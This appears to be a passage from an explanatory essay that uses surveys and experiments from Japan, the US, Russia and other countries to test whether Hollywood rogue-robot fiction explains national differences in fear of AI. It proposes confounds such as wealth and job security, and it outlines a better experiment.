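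MacDorman and colleagues suspected that people might not report their real feelings, especially in a country whose people consider it friendly to robots. They tested staff at Indiana University and Osaka University with a questionnaire and a timed sorting task. The task was to sort silhouettes of robots, humans, weapons and harmless objects using two keys. Someone who sorts faster when robots and weapons share a key probably associates the two.

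The questionnaire gave mixed results. Both groups preferred people to robots, but the Americans had a stronger preference. Among men, the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers compared men with men because 95% of the Japanese participants were male. The Americans rated robots as slightly dangerous, while the Japanese were neutral. But both groups said people were more threatening than robots, and the Americans said so more firmly.

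In the sorting task, both Americans and Japanese associated weapons more with robots than with humans. The association was somewhat stronger among the Americans. American men scored 0.23 and Japanese men scored 0.15, where zero means no association either way. This result fits the usual claim best, because *The Terminator* is about an armed robot. But a second version of the task, which used pleasant and unpleasant words, showed no difference between the countries.

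MacDorman and colleagues warn that people can pick up such associations from their culture without believing them. Similarly, the Budapest students could easily picture a robot war but didn't expect one. Age mattered more than nationality. With both countries combined, people over about 44 scored 0.26 and younger people 0.14, even though the younger group had been children, teenagers or students when *The Terminator* came out.

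*Cultural Variations in Human Agent Interaction* (Kanya, 2024), a diploma thesis partly about Austria, also did not confirm Japan's reputation for being friendlier to robots. However, most of this research is much older than ChatGPT, and all of it is about robots, which people may like even if they fear chatbots.

### Eight countries in 2019

The best older comparison for AI itself is Kelley, Yang and colleagues' *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021). They surveyed 10,005 people online in July 2019 and asked what feelings or emotions the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind. They sorted the answers into groups, and one answer could belong to several. The last two columns come from a separate question about AI's long-term effect on society, asked only of people who had heard of AI.

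| Country | Worrying | Exciting | Mostly good for society | Mostly bad for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 33% | 14% | 20% | 15% |
| Australia | 31% | 17% | 18% | 14% |
| France | 31% | 10% | 18% | 14% |
| United States | 30% | 15% | 21% | 17% |
| Brazil | 21% | 23% | 38% | 7% |
| South Korea | 14% | 6% | 23% | 8% |
| Nigeria | 11% | 25% | 37% | 4% |
| India | 9% | 36% | 51% | 8% |

The evidence for the claim about English-language fiction is mixed. Three of the four most worried countries are mainly English-speaking, but the French were just as worried. Nigerians, who took the survey in English, were about a third as worried as Americans.

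South Korea is a better case for the claim. It is a rich country, yet only 14% of answers there expressed worry. Kelley and colleagues connect this with everyday experience, because South Koreans often mentioned voice assistants and home automation. But in the same survey, 61% of South Koreans expected AI to weaken personal relationships, more than in any other country. Culture may influence which fears people have, as the weakest of the three claims about fit would predict, but nobody has shown that South Korean fiction is unusually concerned with loneliness.

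We can't tell from the survey whether Americans feared a robot uprising more than people in other countries did, because the "worrying" group mixed fears of AI taking over with fears about privacy and jobs. Answers that named Skynet or the Terminator went into a different group, "futuristic", along with answers that just called AI advanced.

The Indian figures should also be read with caution. Kelley and colleagues warn that members of Indian survey panels are known for giving answers they think others will approve of. The Indian participants were 30 years old on average and 70% were men, so they didn't represent the country well.

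### Newer polls

According to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62% of Britons in the latest AI Monitor, the polling company's regular international survey, said that products and services using AI made them nervous, compared with an average of 50% across 32 countries. 29% of Britons said such products excited them. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35% of Americans called AI's present effect on society negative and 10% positive, while most thought it was mixed. Americans were also the most likely of any nationality to expect AI to make their country's economy worse.

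Ipsos describes Americans, Canadians, Australians and Britons as more nervous and less excited about AI. These countries share films, but they also share a language, a good deal of news and a high standard of living, any of which could make their opinions similar.

Japan's survey answers are harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's *public opinion* (2026), a chapter of a yearly report on AI, shows how many people in each country agreed with eight statements, some hopeful and some not, in the 2025 Ipsos survey. Agreement was very high in China and Indonesia and among the lowest in Japan. If few Japanese people say AI makes them nervous, that doesn't mean Astro Boy has reassured them, because few agree with the hopeful statements either. They may just be reluctant to agree with strong statements in surveys.

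India had the sharpest rise in nervousness about AI of any country between 2024 and 2025. Indians can't have replaced their stories about robots in a year, so something else must have changed.

Other international surveys find a similar division between richer and poorer countries. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, followed by the French, the British and the Germans. Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Many respondents said AI that "takes control" was a major source of anxiety. Comparing that fear across countries would test the claim about stories much better than comparing general optimism.

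Results also depend heavily on how a pollster words that general question. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries, though worry is high in Western ones. Pew Research Center's international results, published the same month, showed little excitement anywhere. Its question lets people say they are equally excited and concerned, and many do.

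### How far Hollywood's stories have spread

Comparing countries works only if their people know different stories, which is increasingly doubtful. In *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on science fiction and AI, Pintér (2026) notes that most of the science fiction the general public knows has come from America for decades, because of Hollywood. The Budapest students mentioned only Western films, and people interviewed about AlphaGo's match in Seoul brought up Skynet and HAL.

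The survey by Kelley and colleagues includes a similar example from Brazil, where one respondent expected AI to help in several important areas but feared that a system would become too autonomous and "turn against us". That is the rogue-machine story, but Brazilians were much more hopeful about AI than Americans were, so knowing the story evidently doesn't make a whole country pessimistic.

Pintér concludes that the effect of science fiction on the public depends heavily on context. He also describes the researcher Jenny Kitzinger's argument that scientists use science fiction as an alibi, blaming films for people's fears about a technology so that they don't have to discuss whether the fears are reasonable. People who attribute American pessimism to Hollywood could also fail to consider whether that pessimism is reasonable.

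A Russian survey measured the fear of losing control of AI more directly, though in only one country. The newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda reports that the website Naked Science and the pollster Russian Field surveyed 1,800 adults online from 3 to 6 November 2026, asking whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. About 59% called them justified, including 18% who said definitely so, while 31% called them exaggerated.

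| Age | Called the fears justified |
|---|---|
| 18–29 | 49% |
| 30–44 | 55% |
| 45–59 | 62% |
| 60 and over | 68% |

Russians over 60 are more worried than younger Russians, the opposite of what we might expect if Hollywood were the main cause. The older group grew up in the Soviet Union, where few American science fiction films reached the cinemas. One of the best-known robots of their youth was the hero of *The Adventures of Elektronik*, a 1979 television film about a friendly robot boy who wants to become human. Younger Russians grew up with *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*.

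But older people differ from younger ones in many other ways, such as how much they use AI, and they have had decades to catch up on American films. People can also call a fear justified without feeling it. The survey took place after the July break-in and the September warnings, so some Russians may have been thinking of real events.

### Rich countries and insecure jobs

Income is the most obvious confound. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) compares the medians for 18 high-income and 18 middle-income countries, using surveys from the first half of the year.

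| Answer | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in the next 20 years | 55% | 36% |
| AI will widen the gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 40% | 31% |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% |
| Have heard nothing at all about AI | 9% | 28% |

Part of the calm in poorer countries may be lack of information, since people who have never heard of AI can't worry about it. On jobs, 34% of people in the middle-income countries were unsure, compared with 22% in the richer ones. South Korean views on jobs also give a different picture from the 2019 survey. In Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), about seven in ten or more people in South Korea, Australia and the United States expected job losses.

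Pew Research Center found that a country's wealth was much less closely related to general concern than to fears about jobs and inequality. Stories could explain some of the differences in general concern that wealth doesn't, but so could trust in government, economic growth and job security.

Job security is another possible explanation for how people in Japan react to robots. By 2000, Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per person as the United States, but MacDorman and colleagues say that Japanese companies that brought in robots usually retrained their workers, while American companies more often dismissed them. Japanese car workers therefore had less reason to fear robots, regardless of the stories they had read as children. A growing economy could have a similar effect, because people who expect new jobs to appear have less reason to worry about losing old ones. GZERO Media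 links optimism about AI in developing countries to hopes that it will bring growth and opportunity.

Few simple explanations fit Singapore. It is rich, English is widely used, and its cinemas show Hollywood films. Yet Stanford HAI places it among the optimistic countries of Southeast Asia. Pew found that people in richer countries generally expect more job losses, but Singapore was an exception. Singaporeans tend to trust their government, which may be part of the reason, but one country is not enough evidence to tell.

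A better comparison would use people with similar incomes, job protection and trust in government who grew up with different stories, but such people are hard to find. Researchers could more easily run the same experiment in Japan and the United States. Each participant would read about one of two equally dangerous AI systems, only one of which behaves like a rogue machine, and then say how worried they were about lost jobs, misuse by people and loss of control.

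The researchers would first compare the two groups of readers within each country, so that national differences in income, trust and willingness to agree with survey statements would mostly cancel out. If stories matter, the rogue features should add more worry in the United States than in Japan. The researchers would also need to ask which films and comics each person knew, because a Japanese participant may know *The Terminator* as well as Astro Boy. Otherwise, a similar result in both countries could mean that the story has no effect or that everyone has heard it.
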